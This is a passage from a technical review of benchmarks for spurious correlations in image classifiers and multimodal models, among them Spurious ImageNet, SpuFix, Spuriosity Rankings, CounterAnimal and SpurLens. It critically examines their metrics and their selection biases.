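Spurious ImageNet itself used a looser rule that required only two of the four classifiers to predict the class. Two people then had to agree that a photograph showed the feature but not the object. Besides the feeders, graffiti, eucalyptus and water jets, the dataset includes US flags without a flagpole, storefronts for the class "bookshop", riverside houses for "gondola" and handwriting for "quill".

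The researchers used 100 of their 322 features, one per class. The average score therefore covers only classes with a known problem and isn't an estimate for all of ImageNet.

The feature names are approximate. OpenImages contains few hummingbird feeders, and many of the pictures retrieved for "hummingbird" show red flowers. In *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation*, MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that changing the colour of a red flower that a network had labelled "hummingbird" changed the label. However, a backpack in the style of the red flower was not labelled "hummingbird". The test was informal and used only a few pictures, but colour seems to matter for this feature without being enough on its own.

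### The mean AUC

For each class, the benchmark compares the 75 photographs without the object with ImageNet's validation photographs of the class. The score is the AUC, calculated from the probability that the classifier gives to the class. Suppose three hummingbird photographs get probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four feeder photographs without hummingbirds get 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The hummingbird photograph has the higher probability in 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The mean AUC is the average over the 100 classes.

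To do well on this measure, a classifier only has to give "hummingbird" a lower confidence for a photograph of an empty feeder than for one of a hummingbird. It doesn't need a correct label for the feeder, which partly answers the objection that a 1,000-class network has no "none of these" option.

The AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities. If every hummingbird gets at least 0.97 and every feeder gets between 0.93 and 0.96, the AUC is a perfect 1, even though the classifier labels every feeder "hummingbird". Similarly, a ConvNeXt-L pre-trained on ImageNet-21k had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill" but still labelled most of the photographs of handwriting "quill". Neuhaus and colleagues give the share as 71% in one place and 76% in another, but in the predictions they list, "quill" ranks first for 62 of the 75 photographs (83%).

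A network can also get a low AUC because it is bad at recognising hummingbirds, even if it treats feeders no worse than other networks do. If the three hummingbirds in the example got 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 while the feeders' probabilities stayed the same, the AUC would drop from 0.75 to 0.5. The network with an AUC of 0.69 for "puck" labelled all 75 photographs without a puck "puck". The paper's explanation is that pucks are so small in the training photographs that the network never learned to recognise them.

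### Scores by training data

The table shows some of the results. VOLO and BEiT are transformers.

| Model | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L (CLIP) | LAION, then ImageNet | 87.8% | 0.879 |
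| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-L/14 (CLIP) | LAION, then ImageNet | 88.2% | 0.912 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| BEiT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 88.6% | 0.921 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k only | – | 0.931 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k only | – | 0.943 |

Most of the models pre-trained on larger datasets scored between 0.879 and 0.921, and the best model trained on ImageNet alone scored 0.882. But a ResNet-50 pre-trained on 100 million images scored only 0.804, while one trained on ImageNet alone scored 0.851.

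More accurate networks also tend to have higher AUCs, as we should partly expect if recognising the object raises the AUC. But the relationship is loose. ResNet-101 is more accurate than ResNet-50 (82.8% against 81.2%), yet its mean AUC is much lower (0.748 against 0.851).

ImageNet-21k probably helps because it has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so a network trained on it learns to tell a flag from a flagpole. Some of the advantage may come simply from having more labels, since a photograph of a flag can get a high probability for "flag", which leaves less for "flagpole". Further training on the 1,000 classes removes the extra labels, and the ConvNeXt-L's mean AUC fell from 0.943 to 0.910. The paper reports a similar fall for Swin transformers, but its table shows a rise, from 0.808 to 0.877 for the smaller Swin.

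A model with a good average AUC can still do very badly on some classes. Even after pre-training on ImageNet-21k, the AUC for classes such as "bakery", "flagpole", "wing" and "pole" can be as low as 0.5, no better than chance.

### SpuFix

Since the class score is a sum of contributions, it is easy to remove one of them. SpuFix subtracts the contribution of every direction that people marked as spurious, but only where it is positive:

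new score of class k = old score − sum of the positive contributions of its spurious directions

If somebody marks the first direction in the worked example as spurious, the empty feeder's score falls from 6.6 to 3.8. The score for the bird on a branch stays at 4.6, because that direction contributes 0 to it. The score for the bird at a feeder falls from 7.2 to 4.4, partly because the direction also includes the bill. Both birds now score higher than the empty feeder, without retraining the network or labeling more photographs.

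Other networks have different activations, so the robust network's directions can't be used in them. For each spurious direction, SpuFix uses the class's training photographs to find the direction in the other network along which activations vary most closely with the robust network's contributions. It then removes that direction's positive contributions in the same way.

| Model | Training data | Mean AUC | Mean AUC with SpuFix |
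|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ViT-L/14 (CLIP) | LAION, then ImageNet | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| BEiT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.921 | 0.927 |

The robust ResNet-50 improved on 95 of the 100 classes, while its ordinary accuracy fell by 0.6 points. On "flagpole", its AUC rose from 0.279 to 0.819. The starting value was below 0.5, which means the network had usually given "flagpole" a higher confidence score for a photograph of a flag without a pole than for one of a real flagpole. Strong networks gained much less, but their accuracy rarely changed by more than 0.1 points.

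The test favours SpuFix because the researchers chose the photographs by the same contributions that SpuFix removes. To check for this, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 30 more photographs without using any network: ten of feeders, ten of buildings or canals without a gondola, and ten of US flags without a flagpole. The robust ResNet-50 gave the spurious label to 21 of the 30 without SpuFix and to 7 with it. The improvement on the robust network is therefore real, at least for these three classes. The researchers did not run this check on the stronger networks, although the gains there are small enough to need it.

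The robust network had labelled seven of the ten flag photographs "flagpole", and with SpuFix it labelled five of those seven "parachute". ImageNet has no class for flags, so no label could be correct. The more useful change is that the average probability of "flagpole" on the ten photographs fell from 0.70 to 0.05.

### The effect of the selection rule

A photograph entered Spurious ImageNet only if it fooled at least two of the four classifiers. This probably lowers the scores of those four, and of networks that make similar mistakes, relative to those of other networks. The paper doesn't report this effect, so this is an inference from how the researchers built the dataset.

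Suppose, for example, that five networks are equally good, that each mislabels 20% of feeder photographs as "hummingbird", and that their mistakes are independent. Four of them select the photographs, keeping those that at least two of the four mislabel. The chance that a photograph is kept is 1 − 0.8⁴ − 4 × 0.2 × 0.8³, or about 18%. Each of the four selecting networks is wrong on about 54% of the kept photographs, while the fifth is wrong on only 20%. Real networks share many mistakes, which makes the difference smaller. If all five networks mislabeled exactly the same photographs, there would be no difference.

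The published scores are consistent with some effect of this kind. The ConvNeXt-B trained on ImageNet alone scored 0.802, and the two EfficientNet-B5s scored 0.828 and 0.829. ResNet-50 (0.851) and ViT-B/16 (0.850) scored higher, although they are less accurate on ordinary photographs. But ResNet-101, which wasn't used in the selection, scored lower than all of these, so the pattern isn't clear enough to prove the effect.

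MaungMaung and colleagues made a more direct comparison by counting how many of the photographs in six classes fooled each of four networks. Of the four, only the robust ResNet-50 had been used in selecting the photographs.

| Network | Hummingbird | Freight car | Fireboat | Gondola | Flagpole | Koala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 93% | 99% | 64% | 99% | 100% | 48% |
| ResNet-50, older version | 60% | 73% | 67% | 49% | 95% | 48% |
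| ResNet-50, newer version | 37% | 89% | 68% | 73% | 97% | 51% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33% | 83% | 45% | 51% | 97% | 39% |

On average, the robust network predicted the absent object in 84% of the photographs, and the other three networks did so in between 58% and 69%. The difference is largest for "hummingbird" and "gondola" and absent for "fireboat" and "koala". The directions used to rank the photographs came from the robust network, but this selection can't be the whole explanation, because that network is also the least accurate of the four.

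The table also supports the benchmark's main claim. The two ordinary ResNet-50s and the ViT-B/16 were not used to select the photographs, yet at least a third of the photographs in every class fooled them, so these features are clearly harmful for networks other than the ones used to build the dataset. The selection rule is a bigger problem for rankings, because a difference of two or three hundredths in mean AUC between a ConvNeXt and a transformer could come from the choice of the four classifiers.

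It may also exaggerate the benefit of pre-training. All four classifiers were probably trained on ImageNet alone. If so, the dataset contains pictures that fool such networks and leaves out pictures that fool only networks trained on other data. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* raises this objection to test sets curated with ImageNet-trained models in general, since CLIP may have learned different spurious features from its own training data. A set of photographs chosen only by people, like the 30 used to check SpuFix, would avoid both problems but take much longer to collect.

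### Adding the feature to a picture

Neuhaus and colleagues also used an image generator to add spurious features to existing photographs, aiming to change little else. In their five graffiti examples, which include pictures of stone walls, the robust network's prediction changed to "freight car" with a probability of at least 84%. This change is expected because the editing procedure directly raises the probability of the new class. The generator drew graffiti and no part of a freight car, which is stronger evidence that the network associates graffiti with freight cars.

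*DiG-IN* (2023) made similar edits for several of the features in Spurious ImageNet, including the water jet of a fireboat and the foam around a great white shark. Changing the feature while leaving the object mostly intact could significantly raise or lower the classifier's confidence in the class.

MaungMaung and colleagues generated new pictures by fine-tuning an image generator on six photographs per class, each of which had fooled all four networks in their study. The generated pictures fooled the networks more often than the originals in nearly every case. For "hummingbird", the share that fooled ViT-B/16 rose from 33% to 98%. Such pictures are useful for anyone who needs many examples that fool a network, but they make the selection problem worse, because the fine-tuning used only the most misleading photographs.

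### Asking a yes-or-no question

Multimodal language models don't have to choose from 1,000 classes, so they can correctly answer "no" when asked whether a photograph of an empty feeder shows a bird. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) asked three of these models questions such as "Can you see a dam in this image?" and looked for photographs where the model wrongly answered yes. They used the names of 380 kinds of object, including the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet.

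For each object, a language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might mislead the model under test. An image generator turns these into pictures and adjusts them until the model answers that the object is present but a separate object detector doesn't find it. The method then searches a web collection of several billion images for real photographs similar to the generated ones, keeps those that cause the same mistake, and looks for more photographs like them. It reports only groups of similar photographs, not isolated mistakes. A simpler version searches with the written descriptions instead of generated pictures.

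The two versions of the search together found about 950,000 images in more than 19,000 groups. Some of the associations also appear in ImageNet classifiers. For example, natural waterfalls made one model report a dam, and waterfalls are also the spurious feature for "dam" in Spurious ImageNet. Others are harder to explain, such as beads that made a model report a leopard. The totals count the misleading photographs the search could find and don't measure how often the models are wrong. An object detector checked that the object was absent, a task people did for Spurious ImageNet. Augustin and colleagues set the detector's threshold very low so that it would rarely overlook a real object.

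*SpurLens* (2025) also tests multimodal language models on the 100 classes. Neither study reports a mean AUC, and the newest networks in the original table date from 2023, so readers can't use these results to rank newer models against the classifiers that Neuhaus and colleagues tested.

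## Photographs with and without the spurious feature

Spurious ImageNet tests whether a classifier reports an object that isn't there, but not whether it misses an object that appears without its usual feature, such as an otter on land. To measure that, researchers compare accuracy on two groups of unaltered photographs of the same object, one with the feature and one without it. They form the groups by sorting existing photographs, so the results depend heavily on the sorting method.

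### Ranking photographs within a class

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues rank the photographs in each class by "spuriosity", the degree to which the class's known spurious features are visible. They use the 630 spurious neural features, spread over 357 classes, that workers identified for Salient ImageNet-1M. The score compares each feature's activation with its usual level in the class:

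spuriosity = average over the class's spurious features of (activation − class mean) / class standard deviation

Suppose the class "otter" has two spurious features, water and rocks. The water feature has a class mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so a photograph with an activation of 4 is 2 standard deviations above the mean. The rocks feature has a class mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the same photograph's activation of 0.5 is 1 standard deviation below the mean. The photograph's spuriosity is the average of these two scores, (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5.

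ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, and the researchers compare the two ends of the ranking:

spurious gap = accuracy on the 10 highest-ranked photographs − accuracy on the 10 lowest-ranked

They prefer this to Salient ImageNet's noise test because noise creates images unlike those a network normally receives, the results depend on the strength of the noise, and noise affects some networks more than others. Sorting requires choosing only the group size, and they report that their results are stable when it changes. However, sorting gives less control over what else differs between the groups. Otters on land may also be further from the camera or partly hidden by grass, and either could lower accuracy.

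Waterbirds provides a check on the ranking because its spurious feature, the background, is known. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues fitted a new last layer for Waterbirds on the same robust network's neural features. Some of these features responded entirely to the background, and the waterbirds with the lowest activations on them stood on land, as expected.

### The gap in 89 models

The study tested 89 models, including convolutional networks, transformers, self-supervised models and CLIP. All of them were 10 to 30 points less accurate on the low-ranked photographs. The variance of the gap was 3.1 times larger across classes than across models, and the correlation between two models' class gaps averaged 0.69. The researchers conclude that a model's biases depend far more on its training data than on how it was trained. CLIP models that had not been trained on ImageNet's labels agreed least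 with the others, which fits this conclusion.

The correlation probably overstates how much the models share, because every model classified the same 20 photographs in each class. At 80% accuracy, the difference in accuracy between two groups of ten has a standard error of √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or about 18 points. If three very difficult photographs happen to land in the low-ranked group, most models will misclassify them and their gaps will all rise, even if the ranking has nothing to do with spurious features. The same noise inflates the variance across classes. Repeating the analysis with random rankings would show how large the effect is.

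The average gaps are much more reliable than the gaps for single classes. Averaging over 357 classes reduces the standard error from 18 points to about 1, so chance can't explain an average gap of 10 to 30 points.

The researchers also compare models by effective robustness. They fit a line that predicts a model's accuracy on low-ranked photographs from its accuracy on high-ranked ones, then measure how far each model's actual accuracy is above or below the prediction. If the line predicts 60% and a model scores 66%, its effective robustness is 6 points. CLIP did best on this measure, but it lost much of its advantage when it classified photographs with a last layer trained on ImageNet instead of comparing them with class names. Adversarially trained networks did worst.

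The ranking may have contributed to both results. It comes from an adversarially trained ImageNet network, so the highest-ranked photographs strongly activate features this network uses. Similar networks should do especially well on these photographs, which enlarges those networks' gaps. CLIP may use other features that the ranking doesn't capture.

### When the feature lowers accuracy

In 15.7% of the classes, models were on average *less* accurate when the spurious features were strongly present. The largest such gap was −54.2 points, for "car wheel". The high-ranked photographs in that class show much of the car as well as the wheel, and ImageNet has several classes for cars.

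Moayeri, Wang and colleagues call this spurious feature collision. For example, a car body is spurious for "car wheel" but core for a car class. Of the spurious features they studied, 63.8% are core for some other class. Some of the smaller negative gaps could be due to chance, since each gap compares ten photographs with the feature to ten without it, but a gap of −54.2 is too large to be explained that way.

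Many of the photographs behind the most negative gaps show several objects, and the labelled one is not always the most prominent. A network that predicts "sports car" for a photograph of a whole car labelled "car wheel" has arguably made the better prediction. The researchers therefore suggest using negative gaps to find doubtful labels, and in some cases cropping the photograph around the labelled object.

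Collisions also make the average gap harder to interpret. If one class has a gap of +20 and another has a gap of −20, the average is zero, even though the surroundings change the predictions in both. A small average gap therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores spurious features.

### Fine-tuning on low-ranked photographs

Moayeri, Wang and colleagues also used the ranking for mitigation. They retrained only the last layers of five models on the 100 lowest-ranked training photographs from each of the 357 classes. This reduced the spurious gap by 10 to 20 points and ordinary accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random photographs from each class didn't close the gap.

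The researchers stopped training once the gap fell below 5 points, so the size of the reduction is less informative than it seems. Part of the reduction also came from lower accuracy on high-ranked photographs, where the retrained models did much worse than the models retrained on random photographs. That may be acceptable to someone who needs steady performance, but a smaller gap doesn't by itself mean that a model has become better at recognising otters on land.

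### CounterAnimal

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* introduces CounterAnimal, a set of photographs of animals in common and less common surroundings. It is meant to test CLIP on spurious features that CLIP itself has learned. The researchers argue that CLIP may look robust on older tests only because those tests target the weaknesses of ImageNet models. CLIP's training data may also include some of the older test pictures.

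They built the dataset in four steps:

1. They searched iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations, for animals that are ImageNet classes, and took the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each.
2. They removed photographs that were mislabelled, damaged or ambiguous, or in which the animal was mostly hidden or too small.
3. They labelled the background of each photograph by hand, using 14 categories such as water, snow, grass and sky.
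4. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the classes whose accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

The result has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model that chose the groups was a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, which picked from all 1,000 ImageNet class names. These are some of its results:

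| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | snow | 97.6% | grass | 70.9% |
| Black swan | water | 93.6% | earth | 68.9% |
| Flamingo | water | 79.7% | sky | 55.5% |
| Vulture | sky | 87.8% | tree | 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | earth | 56.9% | hand | 17.0% |

A 5-point threshold is low enough that some classes could have qualified by chance. With roughly 160 easy and 130 hard photographs per class and an accuracy of 70%, the difference has a standard error of about 5 points. The drops in the 20 other CLIP models are better evidence because the groups weren't chosen using those models. These drops ranged from 9 to 24 points, which is far too large to be due to chance alone.

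### Larger models and cleaner data

The table shows seven of the 21 CLIP models. DataComp is a dataset of web images filtered for quality. The last column gives the error rate on hard photographs divided by the error rate on easy ones.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (chose the groups) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 1.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 | 1.8 |
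| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 | 1.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |

The model used to choose the groups has the largest drop of all 21, as expected. To avoid this bias, the researchers left out ViT-B/32 and LAION-400M when they studied the effects of scale. They found that larger models had smaller drops and that better data helped, while more data alone didn't necessarily help.

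The error ratio is less encouraging. A hard background multiplies ViT-B/16's errors by 1.7 and those of the much larger ViT-bigG/14 by 1.9, when both train on LAION-2B. Across all 21 models the ratio lies between 1.5 and 2.1, with no sign that larger models do better. Larger models make far fewer mistakes on both kinds of background, which makes the drop smaller, but it isn't clear that they depend less on the background.

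### Does CLIP do worse than ImageNet models?

On CounterAnimal, ImageNet models lost less accuracy on the hard photographs than CLIP models with similar accuracy on the easy ones. The researchers kept the classes and backgrounds on which a CLIP model did badly, which puts other CLIP models at a disadvantage because they make some of the same errors. The dataset's website, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, describes the result as surprising, but this selection makes it much less so.

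The CounterAnimal paper openly states that its dataset is biased towards CLIP's weaknesses. This is reasonable for its purpose, but it is the same selection effect that the paper criticises in ImageNet-based tests, in the other direction. CounterAnimal is good evidence that CLIP models have difficulties with backgrounds that older tests can miss. It doesn't show whether CLIP or ImageNet-trained models rely more on backgrounds overall. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, where an ImageNet-trained network sorted the photographs, CLIP did better.

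The study also gives a theoretical argument that learning from captions provides no additional protection against spurious features. Results from fine-tuning CLIP on data with artificial spurious features were consistent with this argument. Both support the modest conclusion that CLIP is not especially resistant to spurious features. This conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of photographs.

*From What to How* (2025) gives some opposing evidence. It tests how well a model separates photographs of a class from misleading ones. CLIP did better on spurious correlations than linear classifiers, which score a class with a weighted sum of features. Some of the misleading examples used 50 of Neuhaus and colleagues' features, which came from an ImageNet network, so the selection objection applies to those. But the researchers found other examples by inspecting CLIP itself. CLIP did significantly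 worse when a class name was ambiguous, such as "crane", or when the picture contained writing.

A fairer comparison would use one model from each family to select half of the photographs, or have people define common and uncommon backgrounds before running any model.

### The background or the animal?

An animal often looks different in different places. A flamingo in water is usually standing, while one against the sky is probably flying. Vultures in trees and in the air differ in the same way. A lower score on the hard group could therefore come from the animal's pose rather than its background.

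Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to separate these causes in a CLIP ViT-B/16. Their method groups similar patches of an image, prevents the model from using each group in turn, and measures how much the match between the image and the class name falls. They then check whether the important patches lie on the animal or the background.

The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Agarwal and colleagues attributed 6.23% of the easy group's errors and 7.26% of the hard group's to the background. These errors affected about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, so they account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates between the groups. In most of its mistakes on CounterAnimal, the model confused similar animals, such as labelling a jaguar "cheetah".

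This is a serious challenge to CounterAnimal, but it doesn't settle the question, because the method identifies the region that supports the *wrong* answer. Suppose CLIP can't quite tell a polar bear from another bear by its body and usually relies on snow to decide. On grass, it has to rely on the body alone and names the other bear. The analysis would attribute this error to the animal, although the missing snow caused it. Agarwal and colleagues themselves give an example in which CLIP correctly identified a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, from the surrounding water. A fuller test would measure how often correct answers in the easy group depend on the background.

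*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports more direct evidence, using a method called OCCAM to isolate the object before a model classifies it. For some CLIP models, the difference between the two groups hardly changed, staying at about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and about 6 for a ViT-H/14 trained on another filtered dataset. If the difference remains without the background, the animals themselves must be harder to recognise in the hard group, at least for these models. The result depends on how cleanly the method isolates each animal.

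Agarwal and colleagues also built a replacement, COVAR, in which an image generator places the same object in different scenes. It uses 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and 20 backgrounds per photograph. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average compared with the original photographs, by more than 50 points in some classes and hardly at all in others. This suggests that backgrounds strongly affect CLIP's accuracy, although a generator can also alter the object or leave traces of editing. CounterAnimal avoids such traces because its photographs are unaltered, but it can't hold the animal constant.

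### How SpurLens searches for features

Yes-or-no questions can test multimodal language models for missed objects as well as false reports. *SpurLens* does this without human judgements of each feature:

1. GPT-4 proposes 32 objects or background elements that often appear with the class. Further questions to GPT-4 filter out those that are part of the object, look too much like it or are hard to see in a photograph.
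2. OWLv2, a detector that can search for any named object, scores every photograph for each remaining feature.
3. For each feature, the method selects the K photographs with the highest scores and the K with the lowest.
4. It asks the model under test three versions of a question such as "Is there a hummingbird in the image?" and records how often the answer is yes.
5. It reports the feature with the largest difference between the two groups.

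The study calculates two gaps this way:

recognition gap = rate of "yes" with the feature − rate of "yes" without it, when the object is present

hallucination gap = rate of "yes" with the feature − rate of "yes" without it, when the object is absent

The recognition gap is a version of the spurious gap, and the hallucination gap measures the kind of error that Spurious ImageNet looks for.

The researchers ran SpurLens on ImageNet photographs from the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet, with K = 50. For the hallucination gap, they drew 5,000 photographs from outside each class. The table shows how often each model answered yes, averaged over the classes.

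| Model | Object present, with feature | Object present, without feature | Object absent, with feature | Object absent, without feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 98.4% | 91.7% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 97.0% | 83.3% | 18.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2 | 90.6% | 72.9% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 93.0% | 77.3% | 18.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7% | 83.8% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

All five models recognised objects less often in photographs without the chosen feature, and reported absent objects more often in photographs with it. The researchers warn against using these figures to rank the models, because SpurLens may choose a different feature for each model and aims to find strong features but may not find the strongest. All five models are fairly small or inexpensive, so the results may not hold for the largest ones.

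### Choosing the largest of 32 gaps

Reporting only the largest gap exaggerates it. At 90% accuracy, with 50 independent photographs in each group, a gap has a standard error of √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 50), or 6 points. If none of 32 features had an effect, the largest of 32 independent gaps would still average about 12 points.

The study does guard against this, but only in part. For each class and model, the researchers ranked the photographs at random 16 times, kept the largest recognition gap, and averaged the result over 16 repetitions. They report these baselines for four of the models:

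| Model | SpurLens recognition gap | Random baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 6.7 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.2 | 17.7 | 9.4 | 8.3 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 15.7 | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.9 | 8.3 | 3.6 |

Chance could account for most of Qwen2-VL's gap and at least half of the gaps of the other three. The baseline may also be slightly too low, because it uses the largest gap from 16 rankings, while SpurLens starts with up to 32 proposals. For normally distributed noise, the largest of 32 values is about 17% higher than the largest of 16, which would raise Qwen2-VL's baseline to 5.9. The correction should probably be smaller, because the filters remove some proposals.

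The comparison covers only class averages, so it doesn't show which individual features are real. A stricter design would use half of the photographs to choose the feature and the other half to measure its gap.

Two of the study's other checks don't address this problem. When human labels replaced the detector's for 20 features, the new gaps correlated at 0.988 with the originals. This supports the detector's labels, but both sets of gaps came from largely the same photographs, so they share chance variation. The researchers also found that gaps shrank as K grew and became stable at around K = 60. They attribute the shrinkage to the less extreme photographs in larger groups, but chance gaps also shrink as groups grow.

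Selection affects the hallucination gap less because false reports are rare. At a false-report rate of 1%, the gap's standard error is 2 points, and the largest of 32 gaps arising by chance would be about 4 points. The study gives no random baseline for the hallucination gap, but most of the average gaps are well above 4 points.

### Recognition gaps for individual classes

For six of the 100 classes, the table shows the features that SpurLens chose and the smallest and largest recognition gaps among the five models, in points.

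| Object | Chosen features | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby pacifier | teething toy (all five models) | 40.0 (LLaVA-v1.6) | 75.3 (Llama-3.2) |
| Fireboat | tugboat (four models), coast guard (one) | 24.7 (Qwen2-VL) | 46.0 (LLaVA-v1.6) |
| Quill | paper (three models), book (two) | 17.3 (Qwen3.5) | 53.3 (Llama-3.2) |
| Snowmobile | snow (two models), snow shovel (two), trail markers (one) | 2.0 (Qwen2-VL) | 68.0 (LLaVA-v1.6) |
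| Hummingbird | sky (four models), feeder (one) | 2.0 (three models) | 6.7 (LLaVA-v1.6, feeder) |
| Hard disk drive | wall (two models), desk, keyboard and printer (one each) | −2.7 (GPT-4o-mini) | 4.7 (LLaVA-v1.6) |

A gap of 2 points is one photograph in 50, so the results for "hummingbird" are no evidence that these models rely on the sky. Even the 6.7-point gap for the feeder could easily be chance. For "hard disk drive", three models had no feature with a positive gap.

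The gaps for the pacifier are far too large to be due to chance, but they may not measure a spurious feature. A pacifier looks like a teething toy, so the detector may give high scores to photographs in which the pacifier itself is easy to see. The models would then answer yes more often because the pacifier is clearer. A fireboat could likewise pass for a tugboat. The filter is supposed to remove such lookalikes but apparently didn't remove these. The results for "quill" are more convincing, since nobody would mistake paper for a feather pen, and they fit the handwriting that misled classifiers in Spurious ImageNet.

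### False reports and missing labels

The hallucination gaps raise a different problem:

| Object asked about | Chosen features | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | waterfall (all five models) | 5.3 (Qwen2-VL and GPT-4o-mini) | 10.7 (LLaVA-v1.6) |
| Hummingbird | tree (two models), garden, sky and petal (one each) | 0.0 (Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o-mini) | 32.7 (LLaVA-v1.6, petal) |
| Balance beam | gymnast (four models), rope (one) | 4.7 (GPT-4o-mini) | 73.3 (Qwen2-VL) |
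| Academic gown | diploma (all five models) | 25.3 (GPT-4o-mini) | 32.0 (LLaVA-v1.6) |
| Pole | street (three models), building and car (one each) | 46.7 (LLaVA-v1.6) | 62.0 (Qwen3.5) |

SpurLens treats an object as absent if the photograph has a different ImageNet label. But a photograph labelled "graduation cap" often also shows an academic gown, and most streets have poles. Many of the "yes" answers for gowns and poles are therefore probably correct. The researchers excluded three classes from their runs on COCO, another image dataset, because its labels often missed those objects. ImageNet labels are more likely to miss objects because each photograph has only one.

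The waterfall results are more believable because *DASH* and Spurious ImageNet found the same confusion with dams. LLaVA's response to petals also resembles that of classifiers that labelled red flowers "hummingbird".

The study's best evidence of false reports comes from the Spurious ImageNet photographs, because two people had confirmed that none of them contained the object. The study compared them with 75 random ImageNet photographs per class.

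| Model | "Yes" on Spurious ImageNet | "Yes" on random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.5% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.2 | 11.0% | 2.1% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 12.5% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2% | 0.3% |

SpurLens didn't choose these photographs, so picking the largest of many gaps can't explain the difference. The rates are far below those in MaungMaung and colleagues' study, where the four classifiers named the absent object 58% to 84% of the time in six of the classes. Much of that contrast probably arises because those classifiers had no "none of these" option.

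### Hard ImageNet and different prompts

Hard ImageNet provides a similar check on the recognition gap. The researchers sorted its photographs with the original ranking, which uses the robust network's neural features and does not search for the largest gap. The average gaps over its 15 classes were 5.8 points for Qwen2-VL, 12.1 for Llama-3.2, 7.5 for LLaVA-v1.6 and 6.3 for GPT-4o-mini. With 50 photographs in each group, the standard error of each average is about 1.5 points. Multimodal models therefore seem to recognise these objects less reliably without their usual surroundings, but for three of the four models the gap is smaller than the headline figure from SpurLens.

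They also removed the object from Hard ImageNet's photographs by deleting the patches that contained it before the model processed them, which leaves no grey or black area in the picture. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 50.2% of the photographs with the chosen spurious feature and 37.2% of those without it, compared with 6.6% of completely black images. The rate without the feature was thus about three-quarters of the rate with it. Other parts of the scene, or the missing patches themselves, may have caused the false reports in photographs without the feature.

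Changing the question made little difference to the recognition gap. Taking the majority answer to three differently worded questions slightly reduced both kinds of error but left the gap almost unchanged. When Qwen2-VL was asked to describe the picture first, its false reports on Spurious ImageNet fell from 9.5% to 4.0%, but its recognition of Hard ImageNet objects without the spurious feature also fell, from 91.9% to 82.3%, so the model had mostly become less likely to say yes. Naming the strongest spurious feature in the question and warning the model about it didn't remove the gap either.

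## How published detection methods have been compared on ImageNet

Researchers rarely test detection methods against each other on ImageNet. The clearest exception is Neuhaus and colleagues' comparison of their own method, neural PCA, with Singla and Feizi's neural features. Other papers mostly measure something related to detection, or show that a new method finds a few features published in earlier papers.

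### 630 features against 322

Singla and Feizi's method ranks single neural features by how much they add to a class score on average. Neural PCA looks for combinations of neural features that vary most within a class. Across all 1,000 classes, the first search gave 630 spurious features in 357 classes and neural PCA gave 322 in 233. These totals don't rank the methods, because the two searches differed in nearly every respect:

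| | Neural features | Neural PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-50 trained against one type of small change | ResNet-50 trained against several types |
| Candidates inspected | 5 per class | 10 per class |
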